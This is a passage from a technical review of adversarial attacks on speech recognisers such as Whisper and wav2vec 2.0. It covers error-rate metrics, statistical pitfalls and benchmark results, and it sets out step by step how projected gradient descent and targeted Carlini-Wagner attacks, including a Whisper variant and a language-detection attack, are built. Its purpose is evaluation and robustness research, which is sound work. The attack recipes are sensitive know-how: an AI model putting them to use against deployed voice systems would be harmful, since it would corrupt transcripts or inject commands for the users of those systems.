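| Median WER | 10% |

Capping each recording's WER at 100% is the same as clipping its word accuracy (1 − WER) at zero. *Too Good to Be True* (De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026) clips accuracy because looping drove Whisper's as low as −2,061%. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) caps WER for the same reason.

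A drawback of capping WER at 100% is that an empty transcript and 300 invented words get the same score. The cap also makes some published results incomparable. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (Olivier and Raj, 2021), an earlier study of defences, capped WER at 100%, but Olivier and Raj's Whisper results go higher.

The match error rate avoids the need for a cap by putting insertions in the denominator as well:

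match error rate = (S + D + I) / (S + D + I + C)

S, D and I are the numbers of substitutions, deletions and insertions, and C is the number of correct words. This rate can't exceed 100%, and it barely differs from WER when errors are rare. *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* (2024) reports averages of 9.9% for this rate and 10.2% for WER on the same transcripts.

Runaway text also has little effect on the median WER, but a median can hide a successful attack. If an attack ruins the transcripts of 40% of the recordings and leaves the rest perfect, the median WER is zero. Xie and colleagues instead plot the share of recordings whose WER rises by at least a given threshold, such as 50 or 100 points. A recording whose transcript loops then counts once, however long the loop is, and the curve shows whether the attack damages many transcripts slightly or a few badly.

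### Averaging over recordings

The usual WER for a test set, called the corpus WER, divides the total errors by the total reference words across all recordings. An evaluator can instead average the WERs of the individual recordings. Suppose an attack causes four errors in a four-word recording and four in a 36-word recording. The corpus WER is 8/40, or 20%. The recordings' own WERs are 100% and 11%, so their mean is 56%.

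Xie and colleagues report a corpus WER of 35.6% and a mean per-sentence WER of 49.6% for their strongest attack on wav2vec 2.0. Their perturbation lasts three seconds regardless of the recording's length, so it probably covers a larger share of the words in short sentences, which count for more in the mean than in the corpus WER.

Corpus WER is suited to measuring how many words an attack corrupts in a long archive. The mean WER over recordings is more useful for voice commands, where each recording is a separate request. Comparing one study's corpus WER with another's mean can make the second attack look stronger when it isn't.

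### Comparing attacked and clean speech

A high WER under attack may partly reflect errors that the recogniser makes anyway. Shah and colleagues therefore use WER degradation:

WER degradation = WER on attacked speech − WER on clean speech

Xie and colleagues needed this correction when they moved between datasets. Their wav2vec 2.0 model had a clean WER of about 2% on LibriSpeech and 26% on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. A WER of 50% under attack would be a degradation of 48 points on LibriSpeech but only 24 on Common Voice.

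Subtracting the clean error rate from the attacked rate doesn't make the two datasets fully comparable. An attack can spoil only the words a recogniser would otherwise get right, and a poor recogniser has fewer of these. It may therefore show a smaller increase in errors than a good one while producing worse transcripts, which is a reason to publish the clean and attacked rates along with the difference.

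Shah and colleagues' benchmark, Speech Robust Bench, also covers ordinary disturbances such as echo and background noise. Some of these damage the sound far more than others, and a plain average would let the harshest ones dominate. For these they use a normalised version:

normalised WER degradation = WER degradation / estimated loss of sound quality

They estimate the loss of sound quality with DNSMOS and PESQ, the quality predictors described earlier. They reverse the sign of the scores so that higher numbers mean worse sound, then rescale them to a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 25. A slight treble boost gets 11.6 and the loudest white noise gets 100.9. The same rise in WER therefore counts almost nine times as much under the treble boost, because less degraded audio should be easier to transcribe.

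Shah and colleagues do not apply this normalisation to adversarial audio, because the attack builds different perturbations for each recogniser. Suppose WER rises by 40 points for two recognisers, but the audio built against the first has a quality loss of 20 and the audio built against the second has a quality loss of 25. The first would get a normalised score 25% higher than the second, although the plain difference in WER is the same for both.

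Dividing by the rescaled score has another weakness for faint perturbations. The scale has no natural zero, since 50 is the average of the disturbances in the benchmark. Shah and colleagues' universal adversarial audio, which adds the same signal to every recording, scores only 10.3. At scores this low, a small change in estimated quality changes the ratio a lot, and a perturbation more than two standard deviations below the mean would make the ratio negative.

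### Scoring targeted attacks

A targeted attack tries to make the recogniser output a chosen sentence, so it can fail even when the transcript is completely wrong. The strictest test of success is an exact match with that sentence. WER against the target also measures partial success, with 0% meaning a perfect attack. If the target is "open the front door now" and the recogniser writes "open the front door", the attack fails the exact-match test but has a target WER of 20%, and a voice assistant might well open the door anyway.

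The definition of success can also differ within one study. *GhostPrefix* (2026), which describes attacks that play a short sound before the speech, requires an exact match when the attacker dictates the whole transcript. When the attacker only wants to insert a phrase at the start, a transcript counts as a success if it begins with that phrase. The attack succeeded by this looser rule on 92.6% of attempts against Whisper large-v3. The paper also compares the rest of the transcript with the one Whisper gives without the attack and reports a WER of 19%, so the attack often disturbed the following words too, which the success rate does not measure.

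Exact match and target WER mean little without the size of the perturbation. Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for the smallest perturbation that produces the target. It sets no fixed limit on the size, so it nearly always succeeds. When Olivier and Raj ran it in their 2021 study on an older recogniser, DeepSpeech2, the target WER was between 0% and 8% with every defence they tried. But the SNR fell from 27 dB without a defence to 5 dB with the strongest one, which means the attack needed about 160 times as much noise energy against the strongest defence.

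Success rates for Whisper also need to be read alongside the SNR. Olivier and Raj report a success rate of 82.4% for both small.en and large, but the average SNR was 40.0 dB for small.en and 26.6 dB for large, so the perturbations for large had about 22 times as much energy relative to the speech. Medium seems more robust than large by success rate (64.7%), but less robust by SNR (29.5 dB), since its perturbations were smaller relative to the speech.

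These figures also conflict with Olivier and Raj's stated rule that an attack counts as successful only above 30 dB. The average on large is 26.6 dB, which would be impossible if every success had exceeded 30 dB. The 82.4% apparently includes louder perturbations, so the rate under the stated rule must be lower.

An average SNR over successful attacks is also biased because it leaves out recordings where the attack failed. If those recordings needed the loudest perturbations, the average makes the recogniser look easier to fool than it is. A curve of success rate against SNR avoids this bias because it includes every recording at every noise level.

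### Text cleaning and decoding settings

Two evaluators can get different scores from the same attacked audio. One cause is text cleaning, also called normalisation. *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* shows its effect on one set of transcripts:

| Text cleaning | Average WER |
|---|---|
| None | 21.83% |
| Lower case | 18.15% |
| No punctuation | 15.48% |
| Lower case and no punctuation | 11.29% |
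| Whisper's normaliser, with additions for German | 10.16% |

Whisper's normaliser applies only basic rules to languages other than English. *The Hidden Cost of Digits* (2026) finds that the treatment of numbers alone can change WER by up to 2 points and mislead comparisons between recognisers. Alsayegh and Masood found a smaller effect when they rescored their English transcripts with numbers spelled out. WER changed by at most 0.7 points, and the ranking did not change.

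Normalising transcripts can distort the score in some languages. *What is lost in Normalization?* (2024) measures Whisper small's WER with and without the normaliser, which lowered it by 5.1 points in English, 41.5 in Tamil and 152.2 in Malayalam. The paper calls the reductions for the Indian languages suspicious.

Subtracting the clean WER removes only part of this problem. Suppose the transcript of a clean ten-word recording is correct except for wrong punctuation on two words. Without text cleaning, its WER is 20%. If the attack replaces all ten words, the WER rises by 80 points, whereas with cleaning it would rise by 100. Poor text cleaning can therefore make a recogniser look more robust.

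Decoding settings also matter. Olivier and Raj kept Whisper's default beam of five partial transcripts, while Zolkepli, like de Oliveira and colleagues, used greedy decoding, which keeps only the most probable next token. Olivier and Raj did not vary the beam size on Whisper, so their results don't show how much it affects the error rate under attack. Zolkepli also switched off the fallback that retries decoding when the text is repetitive, which may have made long loops more common than they are in OpenAI's own software. But some deployed systems lack that fallback too. According to Zolkepli, vLLM, a program companies use to run models, doesn't offer the thresholds that trigger it.

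Letting a multilingual Whisper model detect the language exposes it to attacks on language detection, and its score may be much worse than with the language fixed to English. The right setting is the one the deployed product uses.

### Choice of recordings and sampling error

White-box attacks are slow, so evaluators often test few recordings. For Whisper, Olivier and Raj used 75 recordings for untargeted attacks and 17 for targeted ones, out of the 2,620 in LibriSpeech's clean test set. With only 17 recordings, the result on a single recording changes the attack success rate by 5.9 percentage points.

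The success rate of 82.4% for Whisper large is 14 out of 17. Wilson's formula gives a 95% confidence interval for a proportion p measured on n recordings, with z = 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 14 successes out of 17, the interval runs from 59% to 94%, and for medium, with 11 successes, it runs from 41% to 83%. These intervals overlap too much to establish which model is easier to fool. If the attack had succeeded on 140 of 170 recordings, the interval would have been 76% to 87%.

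The interval accounts only for chance in which recordings the evaluator picked. A stronger attack might succeed on all 17. Olivier and Raj also used a single target sentence, and a different one might be easier or harder to produce.

WER has no equally simple formula, because errors cluster within recordings. Evaluators can use the bootstrap instead. They draw recordings at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original. They calculate the sample's WER, repeat this many times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. To get an interval for WER degradation, they draw the clean and attacked versions of each recording together.

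Recordings by the same speaker tend to be similarly hard to transcribe, so they carry less information than the same number of independent recordings. *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap* (2019) accounts for this by resampling whole groups, such as all the recordings of one speaker. *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (2022) estimates the groups from the data when nobody has labelled them.

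This could matter for the 2021 study of defences, in which Olivier and Raj attacked the first 100 recordings of the LibriSpeech test set. The set has 40 speakers, who average about 65 recordings each. If the files were sorted by speaker, the first 100 would come from only two or three people.

Small samples are especially unreliable when rare loops dominate the average. If 1% of recordings make the recogniser loop, a random sample of 75 has a 47% chance of containing none of them (0.99⁷⁵). The bootstrap can't correct for this, because it only redraws recordings that are already in the sample.

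Choosing recordings because one model failed on them causes a different bias. Zolkepli collected clips on which large-v3 had looped and found that turbo looped on only 17.2% of them. A test set of recordings that had fooled one Whisper model would similarly give the others an unfair advantage.

### Errors that change the meaning

WER gives every word the same weight. *Beyond WER* (2026), a study of software that writes medical notes, gives an example in which a patient says "I don't see that larger circular rash" and the transcript omits "don't". The resulting note records a symptom the patient denied. The full sentence has 15 words, so this one deletion gives a WER of 6.7%, the same as if the transcript had omitted "that" instead.

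The character error rate (CER) counts wrong characters instead of wrong words, which helps in languages written without spaces and gives partial credit for near misses. Like WER, it doesn't account for whether an error changes the meaning. "Turn the kitchen light off" has 26 characters including spaces. Replacing "off" with "on" reverses the command, while dropping "the" is harmless. Each is a one-word error, so they have the same WER, but the first takes two character edits, a CER of 7.7%, and the second takes four, counting the space, a CER of 15.4%.

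Even so, CER matches people's preferences better than WER on ordinary errors. Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation*, showed 119 people a correct English transcript and two machine transcripts, without the audio, and asked which machine transcript was better. Bañeras-Roux, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Automatic Speech Recognition Using Generative Large Language Models*, used similar French data. Both papers also tested SemDist, which uses a language model to turn each sentence into a vector and measures how much the vectors differ in direction. The table shows how often each measure agreed with people when all the annotators made the same choice.

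| Measure | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| WER | 75% | 63% |
| CER | 86% | 77% |
| Best version of SemDist | Above CER, but not significantly | 90% |
| Language model choosing between the transcripts | Not tested | 92% to 94% for the best models |

Annotators agreed unanimously on only 48% of the English comparisons, so the percentages apply to the clearer cases. Sharma and colleagues recommend character error rate as the default, alongside a meaning-based measure.

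Two sets of transcripts can also have similar WERs but preserve different kinds of words. In *What Do Humans Hear When Interacting?*, Mori, Kawano and colleagues (2025) played short Japanese recordings to people once, asked them to reply, and then unexpectedly asked what they had heard. The listeners' WER was 41%, almost the same as the 40% for Whisper base. But the listeners kept more of the nouns, verbs and other content words, and their transcripts were closer in meaning to the originals (a similarity of 0.87 against 0.76).

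Mori and colleagues then weighted errors by part of speech, based on what people had remembered. This doesn't reliably give errors in negation a high weight, because Japanese usually negates a verb with an auxiliary, and they weighted auxiliaries at 0.85, compared with 1.18 for verbs.

Another option is to have a language model judge whether a whole sentence keeps its meaning. *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026) reports correlations above 0.8 between such judgements and human annotators' averaged verdicts. But *WER is Unaware* (2025) warns that even meaning-based measures may fail to separate clinically dangerous errors from trivial ones.

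These studies used ordinary recognition errors, not transcripts from adversarial attacks. When an attack destroys most of the words, a meaning-based score may add little to WER. Alsayegh and Masood found that such scores largely followed WER on speech from people with motor speech disorders, except in some high-error transcripts that kept part of the meaning. The choice of measure matters more at very small perturbation budgets, where an attack may change only a word or two and a transcript with a WER of 5% could be missing a "not".

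## White-box attacks on Whisper

Most published white-box results on Whisper come from two attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) makes the correct transcript as improbable as it can while keeping the perturbation within a fixed size limit. The other attack, originally built for an older recogniser, searches for the smallest perturbation that makes Whisper output a sentence chosen by the attacker.

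### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued for PGD as a general test of image classifiers, and speech researchers have since adopted it. To use it on a recogniser, the evaluator needs a loss for the whole sentence. For Whisper, Prescott and colleagues use

L(δ) = −Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, x + δ)

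where y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the correct transcript. At every position the decoder receives the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have written something else. This arrangement is called teacher forcing. PGD tries to make L(δ) as large as possible while every sample of δ stays between −ε and ε:

1. Set each sample of δ to a random value between −ε and ε. Some versions start from zero instead.
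2. Run x + δ through the spectrogram, encoder and decoder, then work backwards through the same calculations to get the gradient g, the slope of the loss for each sample.
3. Take a step of size α: δ ← δ + α · sign(g).
4. Project back into the budget: set any sample of δ above ε to ε and any sample below −ε to −ε. Also keep x + δ between −1 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then transcribe the result in the normal way.

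The step uses only the sign of each slope because an L-infinity budget limits each sample separately. Changing a sample with a shallow slope doesn't reduce how much the others can change, so the attack can push every sample as far as the budget allows. Suppose ε is 0.001, α is 0.000025 and one sample of δ has reached 0.00099. If its slope is positive, the step takes it to 0.001015 and the projection returns it to 0.001.

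An L2 budget works differently, since energy spent on one sample is no longer available for another. The step then follows the gradient itself, which puts more energy where the slope is steep, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation if its norm exceeds the limit r:

δ ← δ + α · g / ‖g‖₂

δ ← δ · min(1, r / ‖δ‖₂)

A simpler attack, the fast gradient sign method, computes the gradient once and moves every sample by ε in a single step. This works well only if the gradient stays roughly the same across the whole budget, so PGD recalculates it after each small step. Prescott and colleagues take 100 steps of ε/40, which is enough to reach any point in the budget, since a sample needs 80 steps in one direction to cross from −ε to ε. This takes a lot of computation, because attacking 1,000 recordings requires 100,000 gradient calculations for each model and each value of ε.

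PGD can still miss the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points for each of several images. The perturbations it found were far apart but all had similar losses. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but accepted that a few isolated and much worse perturbations might exist.

Their evidence comes from small images of digits and everyday objects, and it concerns the loss, not the word error rate (WER). Teacher forcing calculates the loss as if the decoder always recovered from its mistakes, so one perturbation can cause a single wrong word while another with the same loss causes errors throughout the transcript.

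### Forcing a chosen sentence

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, which is a CTC recogniser. For a target sentence t, their attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · L(x + δ, t), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ τ

The loss L is now small when the target is probable, and c sets how much weight the target gets relative to the size of the perturbation. The limit τ starts high. Whenever the attack finds a perturbation that works, it lowers τ and continues from there, until it can no longer find one.

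Carlini and Wagner chose ten target sentences for each of 100 recordings and got an exact transcription of the target every time. They measured the size of a perturbation as the ratio of its peak to the speech's peak, which is different from a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). The average was −31 dB, or about 1/35 of the speech's peak, and 95% of the perturbations were between −15 and −45 dB. Each extra character in the target required a perturbation about 0.1 dB larger.

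They then tried a different loss, which stops increasing a character's probability once it is the most probable one. This reduced the average perturbation to −38 dB, but only for a recogniser that uses greedy decoding. With beam search, the same perturbations often gave a transcript that resembled the target without matching it. An evaluator who attacks a greedy decoder can therefore underestimate the size of the perturbation needed against a deployed product that uses beam search.

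Olivier and Raj adapted the attack to Whisper. They kept the shrinking limit and gave extra weight to the first token of the target. In outline, the loss becomes

L(x + δ, t) = −w · log P(t₁ | x + δ) − Σᵢ₌₂ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, x + δ), with w > 1

The first token matters more because of teacher forcing. Once the decoder has the opening words of the target, it can predict the rest fairly easily from its knowledge of language. No target words precede the first token, so the decoder has to rely on the audio, which still favours the words the speaker actually said.

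Suppose the target has ten tokens, and the decoder gives the first a probability of 20% and each of the others 95%. A greedy decoder will probably start with a different token, and it may then transcribe the original speech, because the 95% probabilities apply only after the right first token. The average loss hides this problem. It is 0.21, the same as if every token had a probability of 81%. A larger w makes the attack raise the first token's probability early.

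### The 2022 measurements

Olivier and Raj were the first to measure Whisper's vulnerability to white-box attacks. They attacked nine Whisper models, from tiny to large, and one recogniser from SpeechBrain, an open-source speech toolkit. For untargeted attacks, they ran 200 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) on each of their 75 recordings.

Whisper large had a WER of 1.6% on the clean recordings. PGD perturbations at an SNR of 40 dB raised it to 34.1%. White noise had a similar effect, raising the WER to 32.6%, only at 0 dB, where the noise has as much energy as the speech and 10,000 times as much as the PGD perturbations.

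The amplitudes differ by a factor of 100, whereas the earlier linear estimate for a ten-second recording was a factor of 400. PGD may have missed worse perturbations, and finding them would bring the measured factor closer to the estimate.

The smallest models did far worse than the largest. The perturbations behind the 100% WER for tiny.en, mentioned earlier, had an average SNR of about 49 dB and roughly an eighth of the energy of those that raised Whisper large's WER to 34.1%. The attacks used different kinds of budget, L-infinity for tiny.en and L2 for large, but the L2 perturbations did less damage despite having more energy.

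The paper gives inconsistent figures for one of the untargeted budgets, 30 dB in the text and 35 dB in the table. The table is probably right, because the abstract gives a range of 35 to 45 dB. The difference matters because a perturbation at 30 dB has about three times the energy of one at 35 dB.

The abstract also says that perturbations of 35 to 45 dB can make Whisper transcribe a chosen sentence. That fits small.en, which averaged 40.0 dB, but not medium or large. They averaged 29.5 and 26.6 dB, below the paper's 30 dB threshold for success.

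### Attacking language detection

When the user doesn't name a language, a multilingual Whisper model chooses the most probable language token straight after the start token. An attack on this step has only one prediction to change:

maximise log P(wrong language | start token, x + δ)

Olivier and Raj built a separate perturbation of this kind for each recording. Perturbations at an SNR of 45 dB were enough to mislead the detector, with about a third of the energy of those they used to attack Whisper large's transcripts at 40 dB. They report that the attack on the detector very easily degraded the multilingual models' transcripts.

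The WER may exaggerate how much information is lost here. With the wrong language token in its prefix, the decoder may translate the speech instead of transcribing it, or fit the sounds to words of the other language. A good translation would have a WER close to 100% against the original transcript, as nonsense would, although a reader who knew the language could still follow it. The distinction hardly matters for subtitles or voice commands, since neither output is usable.

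Specifying the language in advance removes this weakness, so the attack mainly threatens services that accept speech in any language. Researchers have also looked for a single signal that misleads the language detector on many recordings.

### A larger test with random noise as a control

Prescott and colleagues published a much larger measurement in 2026. To study whether audio compression can remove perturbations, they first attacked two undefended recognisers, the base versions of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0, using 1,000 LibriSpeech recordings spread almost evenly across the speakers. As a control, they added uniform random noise with the same L-infinity limit. The table gives the recognisers' WERs and the PESQ quality score for the audio that PGD produced against Whisper.

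| ε | Whisper, random noise | Whisper, PGD | wav2vec 2.0, random noise | wav2vec 2.0, PGD | PESQ, Whisper PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 5.25% | 5.25% | 3.94% | 3.94% | 4.64 |
| 0.0001 | 5.28% | 6.75% | 3.89% | 5.77% | 4.63 |
| 0.001 | 5.21% | 38.46% | 3.89% | 10.06% | 4.12 |
| 0.005 | 5.51% | 76.78% | 4.02% | 17.38% | 2.85 |
| 0.01 | 5.60% | 82.09% | 4.43% | 23.23% | 2.16 |
| 0.02 | 6.14% | 95.52% | 5.23% | 34.12% | 1.59 |

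At ε = 0.001, PGD raised Whisper's WER to more than seven times the clean rate, while uniform random noise left it unchanged. The noise is not a perfectly matched control, since it can have less energy than a PGD perturbation with the same limit, and its PESQ score was slightly higher (4.30 against 4.12). But this mismatch can't explain the result, because noise with a limit 20 times as high, and so 400 times the energy, still raised the WER by less than one point.

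The same table gives another estimate of how much more effective adversarial perturbations are than random ones. Noise at ε = 0.02 added 0.9 points to Whisper's WER, while PGD at ε = 0.0001 added 1.5, even though the noise had at least 115 times the amplitude. This agrees well with the factor of 100 for Whisper large, although the model, the recordings and the type of budget were all different.

Prescott and colleagues report an average word error rate (WER) of 38.46% for Whisper, with a 95% interval of ±5.15 points, and 10.06% for wav2vec 2.0, with an interval of ±0.73. If no recording had a WER above 100%, Whisper's interval over 1,000 recordings could not be wider than about ±3 points. So if the paper averages over recordings, some of Whisper's transcripts must have had a WER above 100%, which raises its average by an unknown amount.

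The wide interval also suggests how uncertain the 2022 results are. With 75 recordings instead of 1,000, and equally variable WERs, the interval would be about ±19 points. Whisper large's 34.1% would still be far above its clean WER of 1.6%, but its closeness to the 32.6% under white noise could easily be chance, and the true ratio of energies could be well above or below ten thousand.

### Newer models and stronger attacks

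Neither of these studies attacked large-v3-turbo, the default version, but *TransferBreaker* did in October 2026. The paper is mainly about fine-tuned models but includes white-box attacks on the public ones. Its version of PGD takes 50 steps and adds momentum, so each step also follows the direction of earlier ones. It halves the step size when the loss has not improved for ten steps. The perturbations had an SNR of at least 27 dB. The recordings came from Common Voice, with about four hours for each language.

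| Recogniser | Polish WER, clean to attacked | Portuguese WER, clean to attacked | Arabic WER, clean to attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium | 15.3% to 118.1% | 22.2% to 147.9% | 38.4% to 164.2% |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 13.4% to 128.0% | 16.9% to 158.6% | 37.2% to 158.4% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large (XLSR) | 18.8% to 102.0% | 30.0% to 117.2% | 35.0% to 124.9% |
| MMS-1B | 12.9% to 104.7% | 19.8% to 171.0% | 34.1% to 136.4% |

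The newer Whisper model, turbo, was no safer than the older medium model. It did worse in Polish and Portuguese and slightly better in Arabic. The paper gives no error bars and no results for English, the language in which the earlier studies tested Whisper, so we can't tell from it whether turbo is weaker or stronger than Whisper large was in 2022.

The CTC recognisers XLSR and MMS-1B also collapsed, but their errors differed from Whisper's. According to *TransferBreaker*, the CTC models tended to break words into misspelt fragments, so that the Polish "zbiory byty obfite" became "z biory ble o bfte". Whisper tended to repeat itself or write fluent text unrelated to the audio. In one example, it transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a late train as a subtitle credit followed by "thank you for watching", phrases it probably learned from online videos.

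The paper attributes Whisper's WERs above 100% to such inserted text. Its example doesn't illustrate this, because the invented sentence is shorter than the real one and has a WER of exactly 100%. The two kinds of recogniser differ more clearly in character error rate. On the attacked Polish recordings, the rates were 83% and 79% for the Whisper models but 55% and 64% for the CTC models, whose fragments keep many of the original letters. The Whisper models also had higher rates in the other two languages. A reader might guess some of the words from a damaged CTC transcript, but couldn't tell from the subtitle credit that the original sentence mentioned a train.

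These results also cast doubt on the apparent robustness of wav2vec 2.0 in the English test. If speech has a root-mean-square level of about 0.15 after the rescaling that Prescott and colleagues applied, as in the earlier example, the 27 dB limit corresponds to an ε of about 0.007. At budgets on either side of this, wav2vec 2.0 had a WER between 17% and 23% in the English test, while the XLSR version exceeded 100% in all three languages. Differences in the models, languages or recordings could explain the gap, but the attacks also differ, and a better one might have raised the English figures. The 10.06% at ε = 0.001 is therefore weak evidence that wav2vec 2.0 resists attacks better than Whisper does.

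Liao and colleagues provide more direct evidence that plain PGD can fall short. They attacked Whisper small on 999 LibriSpeech recordings with several methods, running each for 50 steps and choosing each method's strength separately, using the speech-quality thresholds described earlier.

| Attack on Whisper small | WER |
|---|---|
| None | 4.75% |
| PGD | 61.06% |
| PGD with momentum (MI-FGSM) | 77.65% |
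| PGD with momentum and gradients from nearby points (VMI-FGSM) | 78.84% |

All three attacks use only gradients, yet the two with momentum did about 17 points more damage. This seems to contradict the conjecture of Mądry and colleagues, but not decisively. The conjecture concerns the loss that PGD reaches once it stops improving, and 50 steps may be too few to get there. The attacks may also have used perturbations of different sizes, because a quality threshold does not fix the size. An evaluator who ran only PGD would still have reported 61%, when the worst case for audio that passed the same quality test was at least 79%.

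### Error rates at budgets that listeners might not notice

The highest WERs in these studies come from perturbations that people can probably hear. In the test on 1,000 recordings, the PESQ score was 4.12 at ε = 0.001 and 2.85 at ε = 0.005. *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems* (2020), which attacked software that identifies speakers, treats a score above 4.0 as high audio quality. The first score meets that standard, and the second falls well short. A high score does not prove that a perturbation is inaudible, but a drop from 4.64 to 2.85 strongly suggests that listeners would notice a difference.

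The peaks of the perturbations point the same way. Prescott and colleagues rescaled each recording to a peak of 1, so their limits convert directly to the measure that Carlini and Wagner used:

| ε | Limit relative to the speech's peak | Whisper base WER under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | −80 dB | 6.75% |
| 0.001 | −60 dB | 38.46% |
| 0.005 | −46 dB | 76.78% |
| 0.01 | −40 dB | 82.09% |
| 0.02 | −34 dB | 95.52% |

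The largest budget is close to the −31 dB average of Carlini and Wagner's original targeted attack. They compare that level to the background noise in a quiet room while somebody talks, which most people can hear when the talking stops. When Qin and colleagues used the same attack on another recogniser, listeners reported noise in 66% of the clips. The 95.52% figure is therefore weak evidence about imperceptible perturbations.

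The perturbation is much more likely to be imperceptible at −60 dB. If the speech peaks at 75 dB in a listener's headphones, no sample of the perturbation exceeds the equivalent of 15 dB, which is quieter than an ordinary room. A careful listener who turned up the volume might still hear a hiss in the pauses, and nobody has run a listening test on these recordings. For this attack, 38.46% is the highest error rate in the table that might plausibly apply to perturbations people don't notice. At ε = 0.0001 the perturbation is almost certainly inaudible, but Whisper made only 1.5 more errors per hundred words.

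The 34.1% for Whisper large at 40 dB is in roughly the same range. With speech at a level of 0.15, a perturbation that reached ε = 0.001 on every sample would have an SNR of about 44 dB. The two studies suggest that a perturbation near the edge of audibility can make Whisper get about a third of its words wrong, at least under a PGD attack.

The targeted attacks on the bigger models look easier to notice. The perturbations that made Whisper large output a chosen sentence averaged 26.6 dB, which makes them slightly stronger relative to the speech than those in *TransferBreaker*, which people may hear faintly between words. The small.en result, at 40.0 dB, is better evidence that a perturbation few people would notice can control what Whisper outputs.

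Liao and colleagues developed a different kind of attack, a feature-based method, which gave Whisper small a higher WER of 75.43%. They also tested it on ten volunteers, who heard no difference in 86% of pairs. When the volunteers heard the attacked clips alone, they did not find 92% of them noticeably distorted. The paper reports no control in which listeners compared a clip with itself. In the test by Qin and colleagues, people wrongly heard a difference between identical clips 15% of the time, so the 14% of pairs that sounded different here might include many false alarms, but ten listeners are too few to settle this.

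## Ranking recognisers under attack: Speech Robust Bench

The white-box studies of Whisper each covered only a few recognisers, with different recordings, perturbation budgets and versions of PGD. Speech Robust Bench allows a wider comparison because Shah and colleagues ran the same attacks on more than a dozen English recognisers. They also measured how ordinary noise affects each one.

### The benchmark's design

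The benchmark has 114 scenarios. Most alter a clean recording in a controlled way, so an evaluator can compare transcripts of the clean and altered versions. The alterations include white noise, music, echo, filtering, and changes of speed or pitch, usually at four levels of severity. The clean speech comes from LibriSpeech, TED talks (the TEDLIUM dataset) and Spanish audiobooks. Shah and colleagues also use real recordings of meetings, dinner parties and accented speakers.

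Two of Speech Robust Bench's scenario types are adversarial. The recording-specific attack uses PGD to build a separate perturbation for each recording. The set-wide attack uses PGD to fit one perturbation to a development set (500 recordings for LibriSpeech), then adds that perturbation to every test recording. Both attacks have budgets of 40, 30, 20 and 10 dB and use the loss the recogniser was trained with, so the loss differs between CTC models and Whisper.

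Shah and colleagues published most of the altered speech but not the adversarial audio, because it has to be generated separately for each recogniser. Anyone adding a new model to the ranking has to run the attacks again.

### How the order changes

The table lists nine English recognisers from most to least robust under ordinary corruptions. The ordinary-corruptions column gives the normalised WER degradation, and the others give the unnormalised rise in WER, in percentage points. Lower is better in every column. Parakeet and Canary are NVIDIA recognisers. HuBERT, like wav2vec 2.0, is a CTC model trained first on unlabelled speech and then on transcripts.

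| Recogniser | Ordinary corruptions | Set-wide attack | Recording-specific attack | The same, LibriSpeech | The same, TED talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 13.0 | 6.2 | 53.6 | 43.6 | 63.6 |
| Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B | 15.0 | 10.9 | 69.1 | – | – |
| Whisper medium | 15.4 | 3.7 | 56.6 | 51.9 | 61.3 |
| Parakeet CTC 1.1B | 15.9 | 8.4 | 71.2 | – | – |
| Canary 1B | 17.5 | 14.8 | 61.7 | 61.7 | – |
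| wav2vec 2.0 large, self-trained | 33.5 | 7.0 | 41.0 | 58.0 | 24.0 |
| HuBERT XL | 33.5 | 13.9 | 36.8 | 54.4 | 19.1 |
| Whisper base | 33.6 | 2.7 | 88.5 | 96.7 | 80.3 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 42.4 | 16.6 | 31.1 | 44.3 | 17.9 |

Whisper large-v2 did best on ordinary corruptions and wav2vec 2.0 large did worst, but under recording-specific attacks wav2vec 2.0 large had the smallest rise in WER. The order nearly reverses again under the set-wide attack, which applies one perturbation to all recordings. WER rose by only 2.7 points for Whisper base, the most vulnerable model under recording-specific attacks, and by 16.6 points for wav2vec 2.0 large. Robustness to attack therefore has to be tested separately from robustness to random noise, and separately for each of these two types of attack.

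The lead of wav2vec 2.0 large also depends on the TED talks. On LibriSpeech alone, Whisper large-v2 has the smallest rise, at 43.6 points, just ahead of wav2vec 2.0 large at 44.3. On the talks, Whisper's rise is 63.6 points and wav2vec's is 17.9. Canary's average covers only LibriSpeech, so the main ranking compares it with models whose averages include a second dataset, which could raise or lower them. Shah and colleagues give no breakdown for Parakeet.

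All the wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT models show this pattern, with WER rising 14 to 24 points on the talks and 44 to 61 on LibriSpeech. Their clean WERs on the talks are 14% to 19%, so the attack has slightly fewer correct words to corrupt there, but that effect is far too small to explain the difference. Shah and colleagues note the pattern without explaining it. These models may be more robust on talks, or PGD may have worked badly on them there, and the WER would look the same in either case.

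### Model size, training data and clean accuracy

Larger models tended to be more robust. In the Whisper family, the rise under recording-specific attacks was 88.5 points for base, about 70 for small, 56.6 for medium and 53.6 for large-v2. Large-v2 has twice as many parameters as medium, but its rise was only 3 points smaller. HuBERT was an exception, with a rise of 32 points for the large model and 36.8 for XL, which is three times the size.

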